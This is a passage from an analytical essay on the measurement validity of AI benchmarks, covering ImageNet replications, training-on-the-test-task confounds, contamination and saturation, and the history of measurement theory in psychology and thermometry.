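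They tested how much such a difference matters by building three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. All the labels were correct, and the versions differed only in how readily the workers had recognized the images as examples of their class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the version that best matched it in this respect, 3.2 points lower for a version with more recognizable images, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the most recognizable ones. That 14-point range is as wide as the range of accuracy across nearly all the modern models in the study. A score such as 78 per cent on ImageNet therefore depends on how the test images were chosen as well as on the model.

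Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, went much further from the original. Their dataset is the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 images in each of 1,000 classes, but differs in most other ways. For instance, ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, while the ImageNot classes are arbitrary nouns that don't appear in ImageNet. No human checked the labels, and many are wrong. They then trained nine well-known architectures (model designs) from scratch on the new data.

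The nine designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. If the two orders were unrelated, the chance of a match would be 1 in 362,880. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet, but each design's relative improvement over AlexNet, the oldest of them, was about the same. The researchers knew which order to expect and could have adjusted each design until it reached its expected rank, so they decided in advance on the same limit on adjustments for all nine.

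Nine designs from a decade of rapid progress are easier to rank than nine from the same year. In a further test on CIFAR-10, most of the best designs were too close to tell apart reliably. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against taking their result as evidence that benchmark scores are valid measures of a model's capabilities.

### Why the order can survive when the level doesn't

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, though they don't claim that it is the true explanation. Give each image *i* a difficulty τᵢ and each classifier *j* a skill *s*ⱼ. The chance that the classifier gets the image right is Φ(*s*ⱼ − τᵢ), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's expected accuracy is:

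accuracy = Φ((*s*ⱼ − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

A new test changes μ and σ, but both are the same for every classifier, so a classifier with more skill has higher accuracy whatever their values. The ranking of the classifiers therefore depends only on skill, while each one's accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the images.

If system A scores 82 per cent and system B scores 79, their values on the scale inside Φ are 0.915 and 0.806. A harder test that lowers both values by 0.4 would reduce the scores to 69.7 and 65.8 per cent. A's lead would grow from 3 points to 3.9 because the curve is steeper near the middle. The better models in the experiment likewise lost fewer points than the weaker ones.

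Bad labels can have a similar effect. Suppose that the answer key to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong at random for a share ε of them. A system with true accuracy *a* gets a mark when it and the key are both right or both wrong:

observed score = *a*(1 − ε) + (1 − *a*)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)*a*

With one label in five wrong, A scores 69.2 per cent and B 67.4. A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, although detecting the smaller gap takes more questions. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summary of work by Hardt's group, reports a proof that collecting a single label for each item is best for ranking, even when the annotators are unreliable.

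Both explanations assume that the test's flaws affect every system alike. When some questions are hard for system A and easy for system B, or when A's mistakes match mistakes in the answer key, the ranking can change as well as the scores. ImageNet eventually had this problem. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores on the original labels with their scores on a new, better set. The two scores rose together among the weaker half of the models, but were less closely linked among the best. Several of the best models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did.

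The skill-and-difficulty model is a simple case of item response theory, so the most natural explanation of why benchmarks worked without a theory of measurement itself relies on one from psychometrics. Researchers could use ImageNet without knowing this, but they would need that theory, or something like it, to predict which changes to a test will preserve the ranking.

### When one system has practised for the test

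In the ImageNet era, competitors normally trained on the same images. But developers of language models each choose their own training data from a large part of the internet, and they seldom publish it. A model trained on many multiple-choice questions may outscore a better model that wasn't, on a benchmark in that format.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They tested 56 base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. Models from after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same computing power by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics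 examples for GSM8K. After that, they found no significant difference between newer and older models.

Fine-tuning might have helped the older models for some unrelated reason, so they also tried to create the gap. They fine-tuned copies of the larger old models and left the originals alone. The copies gained an advantage much like that of the newer models, and it disappeared once the copies and originals had the same further training.

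Memorized questions don't explain the pattern well. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, a model's answer is usually the completion it rates as most likely, and the newer models had no advantage there. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed, the newer models did much better than the older ones. They were better at multiple choice but did not necessarily know more.

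Equal preparation changed the ranking as well as the scores. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, where one moved by 21, and by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU. These models are old, but developers still have good reason to prepare for the tests that buyers look at. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The Olympic organizers didn't ban altitude training, and the researchers think a ban on test preparation would be futile too, so they would rather give every model the same preparation.

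This remedy requires an evaluator to be able to train each model, and many tasks have too little suitable data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that does not need separate task training data. The same models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and a related test, MathQA, before the method was applied, and the two rankings were much closer afterwards.

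The remedy also depends on what the ranking is for. Hardt asks whether you would prefer the better student or the worse one who prepared more. Someone who wants to use a model as it is should look at the unadjusted scores, because preparation is part of what they are getting, while someone who plans to train the model further for a special purpose should look at the adjusted ones. Neither ranking is wrong, and the experiments can't establish which one an evaluator needs.

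### Leaked questions and crowded leaderboards

Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, is a more familiar problem. Suppose systems A and B both have a true accuracy of 79 per cent. A could score 82 per cent, and so appear better than B, if it had memorized one question in seven. If B had memorized as many, the ranking would be fair again, but both scores would be too high.

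Outsiders can rarely check how much a model's training data overlaps with its test data, because that requires access to the training data. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most models have no public figures on this overlap. Developers can check their own data. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks.

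Even when evaluators know that a test's questions leaked into training data, they can't correct the scores by subtracting a standard number of points. According to *The Contamination Paradox*, leaked questions can raise a score a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much a model can memorize and how much memorizing the test reduces its training error.

A ranking can also fail because the leaders are too close together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score that anyone can expect. They studied 60 language benchmarks with an index based on the scores of the first and fifth models:

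*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The figure of "nearly half" depends on how one calculates the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks don't distort the results. A test of 1,000 questions then counts as if it had about 32. If A and B were first and fifth on such a test, the index would be 0.91, or "very high" saturation. With the actual number of questions, it would be 0.06, or "low". When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number for all 60 benchmarks, the order from most to least saturated stayed much the same, with a correlation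 of 0.92, but only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The index is therefore much better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many have stopped being useful.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, although the saturation formula itself favours large tests. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to help, but the study included only four private benchmarks, too few to settle the matter. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing tests regularly, but Hardt's group has proved that progress can stall after a few rounds when people keep adding examples that current models get wrong.

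Saturation can also be a sign of success. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy, and Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the benchmark as essentially solved. When the top models have nearly the same score, they may have mastered the task, or the test may be too small or too flawed to separate them. Telling which is true requires knowing what the test measures.

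### Two arguments about two uses

Defenders and critics of benchmarks both have plenty of evidence, yet they rarely persuade each other. Koyejo thinks this is because the defenders are talking about steering research, which only requires scores to show reliably which direction is better, while the critics are talking about certifying systems, which requires the level of a score to mean something. Koyejo names *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) as the standard statement of the critics' case.

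In 1967 Michael Scriven drew this distinction between formative evaluation, which people do while building a programme in order to improve it, and summative evaluation, which they do at the end to judge whether it works. Koyejo thinks the mistake is to take a number from one use to the other without collecting the extra evidence. The ImageNet replication shows that a ranking can hold up on a harder test, but Koyejo cautions that this is "not a theorem about benchmarks", and that people need evidence to trust each benchmark even as a guide to direction.

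Koyejo draws on a paper he co-wrote, *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. For the researchers, a better score was often enough, and one said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy roles usually wanted more than a score. A software developer had seen colleagues make small changes to code because of a benchmark but had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of one. An engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but of little use for comparing two people.

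Bad scores influenced decisions more than good ones. A sudden drop could lead a team to look for a bug or even end a project, while a high score didn't guarantee a release. This makes sense if teams use the benchmark to tell whether a model is improving or getting worse, because a drop from the previous version suggests that something broke, whatever the absolute score means.

The sample was only nineteen volunteers, nearly all of them men and some recruited through each other, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. But at least some people who depend on benchmarks every day still look for other evidence before they release a system to users.

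### Why a regulator needs the level

A company that distrusts a score can run a pilot and withdraw the product if it goes badly. As Koyejo points out, a regulator often can't run a trial before deciding. It must either act once a system is in use, through monitoring, recalls or liability, or require evidence beforehand. That evidence has to be public and comparable, and it has to stay reliable when companies work to satisfy the wording of the rule.

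A ranking is of little use for deciding whether a system is safe, since even the top system may be unsafe. A ranking can also stay the same while the danger rises, as it could if every company's next model were better at planning cyberattacks.

A regulator needs a threshold, so the level of a model's score matters. If a rule required an image classifier to score at least 75 per cent before a company could sell it, ResNet-152 would pass on the original ImageNet test, with 78.3 per cent, and fail on the new one, with 67.0 per cent. Both tests use photographs of the same 1,000 kinds of object. The regulator would have to say which photographs resemble those the classifier will be used on, and show that errors on them predict the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Similarly, a policy researcher told Hardy and colleagues that informing AI policy takes an understanding of "absolute capabilities,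 rather than the relative capabilities".

Better access for outside evaluators will help with some of this. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving it. Evaluators who can see the training data could measure contamination directly, and those who can train the models could equalize preparation. They would still have to choose and defend the threshold.

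Regulators can work around the problem by allowing a limited release that is easy to reverse, which gives them something like a company's pilot. Sometimes they can also ask for data on the outcome itself, such as cancers in the Swedish screening trial. Koyejo notes that certificates already exist for medical devices and aircraft, but nobody has a general one for open-ended AI systems.

### What the record of success supports

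Critics often underestimate the case for doing without a theory. Researchers built working image classifiers, speech recognizers and language models by trying to raise benchmark scores that nobody had properly justified. When rankings of language models went wrong, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a regression and some controlled experiments to find the cause, then proposed a remedy, all without axioms about ability.

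But ImageNet supported only a modest claim, that one design classifies pictures better than its rivals when all are trained on the same data. The best evidence for this came from Recht and colleagues in 2019, seven years after AlexNet's victory. Researchers who relied on the ranking before then were making a bet that turned out well.

Judging benchmarks by ImageNet also risks counting only the successes, since ImageNet is famous partly because its rankings carried over to other data. Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older image datasets, although the correlation was still strong. We also can't tell how much effort went into improvements that existed only on the leaderboard, because we can't compare that decade with one in which researchers had better theory.

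The record is therefore good evidence that people can choose between systems without a theory, provided that the systems were prepared similarly and the gaps between their scores are larger than the error. We can learn little from it about thresholds, because progress never depended on them. ImageNet scores changed by more than 10 points despite a careful attempt to keep them the same, and this did not harm the field.

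The level of a score can sometimes be meaningful without a formal theory, though. Among the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed, some of the most satisfied with their benchmarks worked on speech recognition. Their metric, the word error rate, measures how often a system gets words wrong, which is very close to what its users care about. A company that needs transcripts with at most one error in 50 words can test the system on recordings of its own meetings and see from the score whether it is accurate enough.

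## Did psychology and physics need a formal theory before they could measure?

Psychologists were already debating this question in 1932, when the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members never agreed. Their test case was the sone scale of loudness, which is based on people's judgements of how many times louder one tone is than another. One member objected that a law about the intensity of sensations is meaningless until somebody explains what it means to add two sensations together. Lengths can be added by laying rods end to end, but there is no obvious equivalent for loudness.

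S. S. Stevens, who had helped create the sone scale, replied with the four scale types in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Under this definition, almost any consistent numbering counts as measurement, and the interesting question is what kind of measurement it is.

### Why the scale should limit the statistics

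Under Stevens's rule, the scale type limits which statistics are appropriate. With a nominal scale, researchers may count cases and report the most common label. An ordinal scale also allows medians and percentiles, and an interval scale allows means, standard deviations and ordinary correlations. Only a ratio scale allows the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

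The rule exists because a conclusion should not change when someone replaces the numbers with others that are equally good. For example, geologists can rank rocks by hardness by seeing which rock scratches which. Suppose the three rocks in group X are numbered 2, 3 and 10, and those in group Y are numbered 4, 4 and 5. X has the higher mean, 5 against 4.3. But the scratch test establishes only the order, so the hardest rock could just as well be numbered 6. X's mean would then be 3.7, and Y would have the higher mean, although the rocks are the same. X's median is 3 and Y's is 4, and Y's median stays higher under any renumbering that keeps the order.

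Stevens was less strict than many later textbooks. He thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly, they should not calculate means from them. But he gave the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results. He warned only that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

### The professor and the football numbers

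The best-known attack on the rule is *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), a two-page story by Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service in the United States. In it, a Professor X teaches students that test scores are only ordinal and that nobody may add them up. But he can't resist calculating means and standard deviations himself, behind a locked office door. He has a breakdown out of guilt and retires. The university lets him sell the cloth numbers that football players wear on their shirts, and gives him a vending machine and 100 quadrillion two-digit numbers to put in it.

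The professor lists all the numbers, shuffles them and fills the machine with them. The sophomores buy theirs first. The freshmen then buy 1,600 and come back to complain that their numbers are too low and that the sophomores are laughing at them. There is also a rumour that somebody has tampered with the machine. The professor asks a statistician whether the freshmen could have got such low numbers by chance.

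The statistician adds up the whole stock, over the professor's protests, and finds a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. The freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. The gap, in standard errors, is:

(54.3 − 50.3)/(16.0/√1,600) = 4.0/0.4 = 10

Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the chance of a gap of more than *c* standard errors is below 1/*c*², whatever the distribution. For a gap of 10 standard errors the limit is 1 in 100, so the freshmen's numbers were probably not a random sample. The professor objects that football numbers aren't even ordinal. "The numbers don't know that," the statistician answers. The professor then draws more than a billion samples of 1,600 from the reshuffled stock, finds only two with means as far from 54.3 as the freshmen's, and goes back to teaching, no longer locking his door.

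The story is meant as a counterexample to Stevens, who gave football numbers as an example of a nominal scale and didn't allow means for such scales. The statistician used a mean anyway and learned something true and useful about the machine.

### What the freshmen were asking about

In *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, Bennett (1954) replied that when the freshmen in the story complained that their numbers were too low, they gave the numbers a meaning they didn't have as labels for players. A player who wears 6 is not equal to three players who wear 2. The players could have worn arbitrary symbols instead, and then nobody could have calculated a mean or complained that the symbols were too low. Bennett warned that people who forget this can get very precise but "precisely meaningless" information.

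Bennett's reply explains why a mean gives no information about the players, but not why the statistician's conclusion was so sensible. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) argues that the test is about the vending machine, specifically how far somebody has biased it towards low numbers. The numbers distinguish players on a nominal scale, but their mean can also measure the machine's bias, which has more structure than the labels do.

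To show this, Zand Scholten and Borsboom imagine many machines with different amounts of bias, any two of which can be combined by drawing from each in turn. The mean of the combined draws lies halfway between the two machines' means. They check that this operation satisfies a set of axioms for averaging, which implies that the bias lies on an interval scale. Stevens allows means on an interval scale, so they conclude that the story illustrates his rule instead of refuting it.

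They also point out that the test detects only tampering that shifts the mean. If the sophomores had removed low and high numbers in balance, the mean could have stayed at 54.3 and the statistician would have noticed nothing. The mean was a good choice because the freshmen had complained specifically about low numbers.

I think a good part of Lord's point survives.

The mathematics of sampling doesn't depend on what the numbers stand for, so the standard error of a mean is correct for shirt numbers, test scores or weights. The reanalysis also creates a problem for Stevens's side. If the mean of a pile of labels can measure the machine that issued them, then the mean of a class's test scores can measure the class's tendency to score highly, and the professor may calculate it openly. On this reading, the rule allows any calculation but limits what people may conclude from it, for example about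 the class's mathematical ability.

Lord made a similar point himself. According to Zand Scholten and Borsboom, he wrote in 1954 that anyone who wants a conclusion about an ordinal property to hold on any scale should use methods based on order. By 2009, other researchers had cited this clarification only three times, although nearly everyone in the debate cited the story. Gaito took Lord's side in *Some Issues in the Measurement-Statistics Controversy* (1986) and similarly concluded that the meaning of the numbers matters when researchers plan and interpret a study, but not while they do the arithmetic.

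### Three views of what measuring is

Hand (1996) applies the rule to statements instead of statistics, a form that both sides could accept, in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, which draws on earlier work by Ernest Adams and colleagues. A statement is empirically meaningful if its truth doesn't change under the transformations that the scale permits. "Monday was warmer on average than Tuesday" is meaningful for temperatures in Celsius, because converting them to Fahrenheit doesn't change whether it is true. "Monday's mean plus Tuesday's equals Wednesday's" also uses means, but it isn't meaningful, because it can be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit.

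Even with measurements on a ratio scale, a vague question can have more than one answer. Suppose four drivers each cover 60 kilometres. In the first pair, one drives at 20 kilometres an hour and the other at 100. In the second pair, both drive at 50. The first pair has the higher mean speed, 60 kilometres an hour against 50, but also the longer mean journey time, 1.8 hours against 1.2. Speed and duration are both good measurements, so a researcher who wants to know which pair was "quicker" has to decide which of them matters.

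Hand thinks much of the quarrel persisted because people held different views of measurement without noticing. He describes three such views and shows how two of them lead to different conclusions from the same numbers. In his example, someone hangs rocks from a spring, one at a time, and gives larger numbers to the rocks that stretch it further.

On the representational view, the numbers stand for relations that people have observed between the rocks. So far they have observed only an order, so they may compare the medians of two groups of rocks, but not their means. To justify comparisons that need more than order, they would have to show that the rocks satisfy further axioms, for instance about what happens when people hang two rocks together. The axioms are essential here because they are the conditions under which the numbers represent more than order.

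The operational view needs no axioms. It comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that a scientific concept is defined by the operations people use to measure it. Herbert Dingle later called any precisely specified operation that yields a number a measurement. The spring procedure yields one number for each rock, so there are no equally good alternative numbers, and anyone may compare the means. But a different procedure measures a different property, so two questionnaires meant to measure the same attitude would measure two attitudes if their questions differed. An evaluator who says that a benchmark score means only performance on that benchmark takes this view, and so can't say that a second benchmark measures the same ability.

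Hand takes his third view, the classical one, from the psychologist Joel Michell. On this view, some properties are quantities whether or not anyone measures them, and the ratio between two weights is a fact to discover. The claim that a property is a quantity is a scientific hypothesis. Combining objects physically can provide evidence for it, but so can other methods. Michell gives the example of temperature, which physicists treat as a quantity even though combining two cups of water at 40 degrees doesn't make water at 80. A supporter of the classical view could use the spring to measure weight because a physical law connects weight with how far the spring stretches.

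So only the representational view requires axioms for measurement. The classical view requires evidence, and the operational view requires a clear procedure. Hand sees a use for both main approaches, the representational for modeling how things are related and the operational for prediction. But in the discussion printed with the paper, the statistician David Bartholomew said the three views are easiest to tell apart in the physical sciences, where the distinction is least needed. With something like quality of life or intelligence, it is hard to say whether researchers are discovering a quantity or defining one.

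### The revolution that psychologists ignored

By the 1960s, psychologists no longer had to add sensations together to find out whether they were dealing with a quantity. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory called additive conjoint measurement, which derives interval scales from order alone. It works when two factors, such as a person's ability and a question's easiness, jointly affect a third thing, such as the chance of a right answer. Suppose that three groups of people answer three questions, with these percentages of right answers:

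| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Middling group | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Strong group | 45 | 75 | 90 |

Stronger groups always do better, and every group does better on easier questions, yet no numbers assigned to the groups and questions can simply add up to produce this order. The middling group does better on the hard question than the weak group does on the medium one, 30 against 25, so the step from weak to middling would have to be worth more than the step from hard to medium. Similarly, 75 beats 70, so the step from middling to strong would have to be worth more than the step from medium to easy. Together, these imply that the strong group should do better on the hard question than the weak group does on the easy one, but it does worse, 45 against 60. Stretching or squeezing the percentages can't help, because the argument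 uses only their order. Theorists call the condition that fails here double cancellation, and psychologists can check it with real data.

Few psychologists took up the formal theory of measurement. The psychologist Norman Cliff titled a 1992 article *Abstract measurement theory and the revolution that never happened*. Michell later opened a chapter, *Quantitative psychology and the revolution in measurement theory*, with Cliff's remark that the revolution "has not yet occurred". Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Michell's work, likewise complains that psychologists conspicuously failed to take up the problem, even though the theory had turned it from a philosophical puzzle into a scientific one.

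Michell (1997) divides measurement into a scientific task, finding out whether a property is a quantity, and an instrumental task, building procedures to measure it. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, argues that psychometricians went straight to the instrumental task. They treated abilities, personality traits and attitudes as quantities without seriously testing whether they were. Stevens's definition hid the omission, because if measuring is just assigning numbers by a rule, anyone with a rule is already measuring. Michell calls this a pathology of science, which is worse than neglect, because researchers failed to test a basic hypothesis and did not acknowledge that failure. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) repeats the charge.

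### Borsboom and Mellenbergh's defence

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) accept part of the charge in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. Classical test theory, an older approach, defines a person's "true score" as their average score over endless independent repetitions of the test. Nobody can run those repetitions, and no data could contradict the definition. Borsboom and Mellenbergh also agree that psychologists often just add up the answers and call the total a measurement.

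But they deny that the charge applies to item response theory. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a person's ability θ and a question's difficulty *b* determine the chance *P* of a right answer:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = θ − *b*

The model combines ability and difficulty by subtraction, so Borsboom and Mellenbergh describe it as a version of additive conjoint measurement that allows for error. The strict axioms don't allow for error, and few psychological tests, if any, could satisfy them, because people sometimes miss easy questions and get hard ones right.

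Researchers also test these models against data and often reject them. Such a test checks the assumption that ability is a quantity together with the assumptions that the questions depend on a single ability and that the curve has the right shape, so a bad fit doesn't show which assumption is wrong. But scientists in every field test hypotheses together in this way, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh see nothing pathological in it.

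They add that double cancellation can fail even if ability is a quantity. Some clever people may get a badly written question wrong because they think of a more complicated answer than the one the examiner wanted. The hard question in the table above might be like this. That question would then have caused the failure, and the other questions could still measure ability.

In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell replies that he accused psychometricians, not their models, of pathological science. He adds that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts, so testing hypotheses together doesn't rule out testing whether psychological attributes are quantitative.

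Borsboom and Mellenbergh have the better argument about axioms, because they show that data can be evidence for a quantity without satisfying the axioms exactly, and that a researcher can keep the quantity even when the data violate an axiom. Michell's doubt about the evidence is harder to dismiss. Without error, the Rasch model predicts that a person gets every question below a certain difficulty right and every harder one wrong. Such answers establish only an order, so the equal intervals depend on the assumed shape of the error. A good fit is some evidence for that shape, but a model that assumes only order might fit the same data just as well.

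Most psychologists didn't adopt these models either. Borsboom (2006) found that serious psychometric modelling was rare throughout psychology, despite a century of technical progress. Psychologists mostly kept using total scores, often successfully. Gaito quotes the psychologist Arnold Binder, who judged that researchers who ignored the rule against averaging IQs arrived at a theory that matches any other in the social sciences for "predictive usefulness". This is good evidence that IQ scores predict things, but it doesn't establish that the difference between 90 and 100 is as large as the difference between 120 and 130.

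### How thermometers improved without a standard to copy

Stevens used temperature as his example of an interval scale, and wrote that people mark off equal intervals by noting equal volumes of expansion. He didn't discuss which substance to use, a question that occupied physicists for about a century. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

In the early seventeenth century, Galileo and others built thermoscopes, glass tubes in which trapped air moved a column of liquid as it warmed or cooled. Thermoscopes had no scale and showed only that one thing was warmer than another. People had reason to trust them because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch. But lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice and cold to one that has been in a hot bath, while a thermoscope gives the same reading both times. So people came to use the instrument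 to correct their sense of touch.

To put numbers on a thermometer, makers needed temperatures that stayed the same everywhere. The temperature of boiling water turned out to vary. One eighteenth-century thermometer, by the London instrument maker George Adams, has two boiling points 8 degrees Fahrenheit apart, one for water that begins to boil and one for water that boils vehemently. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using the steam above the water, which had a steadier temperature. Investigators could discover such problems without a correct scale, because even a thermoscope, which has no numbers, can show whether the liquid returns to the same mark.

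Thermometer makers still had to divide the scale between the two fixed points. Suppose a maker labels freezing 0 and boiling 100 on several thermometers and divides each tube evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, a sealed alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26. Water also contracts as it warms just above freezing, so in that range a water thermometer gives lower readings for higher temperatures. Finding out which liquid expands evenly with temperature would require already knowing the temperature, which the thermometer was supposed to measure.

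The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc looked for a way round this in the 1770s by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should mix to 50, and De Luc found that mercury thermometers came closest to the expected values. The method assumes that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton and others disputed. Zand Scholten and Borsboom model their combined vending machines on the same operation, mixing equal volumes of liquid, which De Luc relied on long before anyone wrote down axioms for it.

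In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tried to assume less. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when filled with air at different densities. Regnault therefore preferred air. His consistency test ruled out mercury thermometers, but it couldn't prove that air thermometers were right, since they might all have shared an error.

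William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. He proposed one in 1848 and revised it in 1854, using the new theory of thermodynamics. Imagine a perfectly efficient engine that takes in heat *Q*₁ at one temperature and gives out heat *Q*₂ at a lower one. Thomson defined the ratio of the two temperatures by the ratio of the heats:

*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂

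Ratios of temperature now had a meaning. Nobody could build a perfect engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases change temperature when they pass through a porous plug. They used the results to calculate how far a gas thermometer departs from the ideal scale. The corrections were small, so Regnault's choice had been nearly right, although he couldn't have proved it. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from an imperfect standard, use it to learn more, then use what they learned to correct it.

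### Which theory came when

Thermometry developed without a formal theory of measurement. Hand traces the representational theory to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and Otto Hölder in 1901, decades after Thomson's temperature scale. Physicists didn't agree on a single theory afterwards, either. *Stevens' forgotten crossroads* describes three rival traditions that emerged in physics around that time, associated with James Clerk Maxwell, Norman Campbell and Bridgman. It argues that the resulting uncertainty allowed Stevens to redefine measurement.

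Physicists developed theory and measurement together. De Luc needed an assumption about how water takes up heat, and Regnault needed one about what a good instrument should do. Both assumptions were small and specific enough for other people to state and challenge. As these assumptions developed, thermometers could support stronger claims, first about the order of temperatures, then about roughly equal intervals between them, and finally about their ratios. Claims about ratios required a theory of heat, the thing being measured, rather than a general theory of measurement.

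Psychology had nearly the reverse experience. Its researchers have had axioms for measuring without physical addition since the 1960s, but no theory comparable to thermodynamics to explain what ability is and how it produces answers. The axioms are useful for specifying what patterns data must show if an attribute is a quantity, but they don't explain the attribute.

Temperature is also a favorable example. Water freezes the same way for everybody, and experimenters could repeat a test as often as they liked with several independent kinds of instrument. Even so, getting from the thermoscope to Thomson's scale took almost 250 years.

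## What is the argument for a formal theory of AI measurement, and does it succeed?

Perrier wants AI researchers to take up the kind of formal theory that most psychologists ignored. Perrier's 2025 paper is an extended abstract, which outlines a theory without building it. It raises an obvious objection to its own project: why not simply observe AI systems and analyse the results statistically, since "is this not what would be done in practice anyway?" Perrier replies with six reasons:

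1. Scientists need measurements that other groups can repeat and build on.
2. Buyers and the public need fair comparisons, for instance of which system resists attacks better.
3. Regulators and auditors need standard ways to measure compliance and risk.
4. Ethical rules about harm and bias need numbers, or at least an order, before anyone can enforce them.
5. Good measures could reveal early signs of new abilities and so help with forecasting.
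6. Formal criteria can establish when a scale really represents a property such as understanding.

These are all good reasons to measure AI more carefully, but most of them show a need for agreed definitions, standards and evidence rather than formal theory. Where formal theory does help, much of it is decades old.

### What the six reasons require

The first reason concerns cases where a research group uses its own unvalidated measure to rate one system as more interpretable than another. If the group publishes its prompts, code and scoring rule, others can repeat the measurement. Researchers are already designing common formats for reporting such details, including *Every Eval Ever* and *Evaluation Cards* (2026). But repeatable results don't make the measure valid. To show that it is valid, the group needs the kind of evidence that psychologists have long collected without axioms.

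*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that many scales and units rest on consensus. But people need something stable to agree on. For example, steam has a steadier temperature than boiling water, and the Royal Society committee could not have changed that by agreement.

The second reason is that a common procedure isn't enough for fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. With a ten-second time limit, for example, a test might measure reasoning in a fast system but mostly speed in a slow one. Conversely, a mercury thermometer and an electronic one work differently, but their readings are comparable if both are calibrated.

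In psychometrics, invariance is the requirement that an instrument work the same way for everyone it measures. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a strict version, based on the Rasch model, to language models that rate text. The researchers collected ratings from nine models and calibrated the scale in three ways: from human ratings alone, from the models' ratings alone, and with the models' ratings anchored to the human scale. This is formal measurement theory, but the researchers borrowed it from psychology.

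On regulation, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) asks whether benchmarks specify the real-world quantity a score measures, and how their tasks relate to actual harms. Benchmark designers can answer both questions with definitions and evidence. Scale types matter more when regulators start calculating risks, as Perrier hopes they will. Suppose analysts rate harms from 1 to 5 and multiply each rating by its probability. A system with a 10 per cent chance of a level-5 harm gets 0.5, and one with a 20 per cent chance of a level-2 harm gets 0.4. But if the ratings only rank the harms, the analysts could equally have numbered those two levels 7 and 4. The results would be 0.7 and 0.8, and the second system would look riskier.

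Ethical rules need definitions more than axioms. A lender could approve the same share of applicants from every group, or apply the same standard of expected repayment to everyone, and the two policies will usually approve different people. Choosing a definition of fairness is a moral and political decision. Once that decision is made, a theory of measurement can help determine what kind of scale the definition supports.

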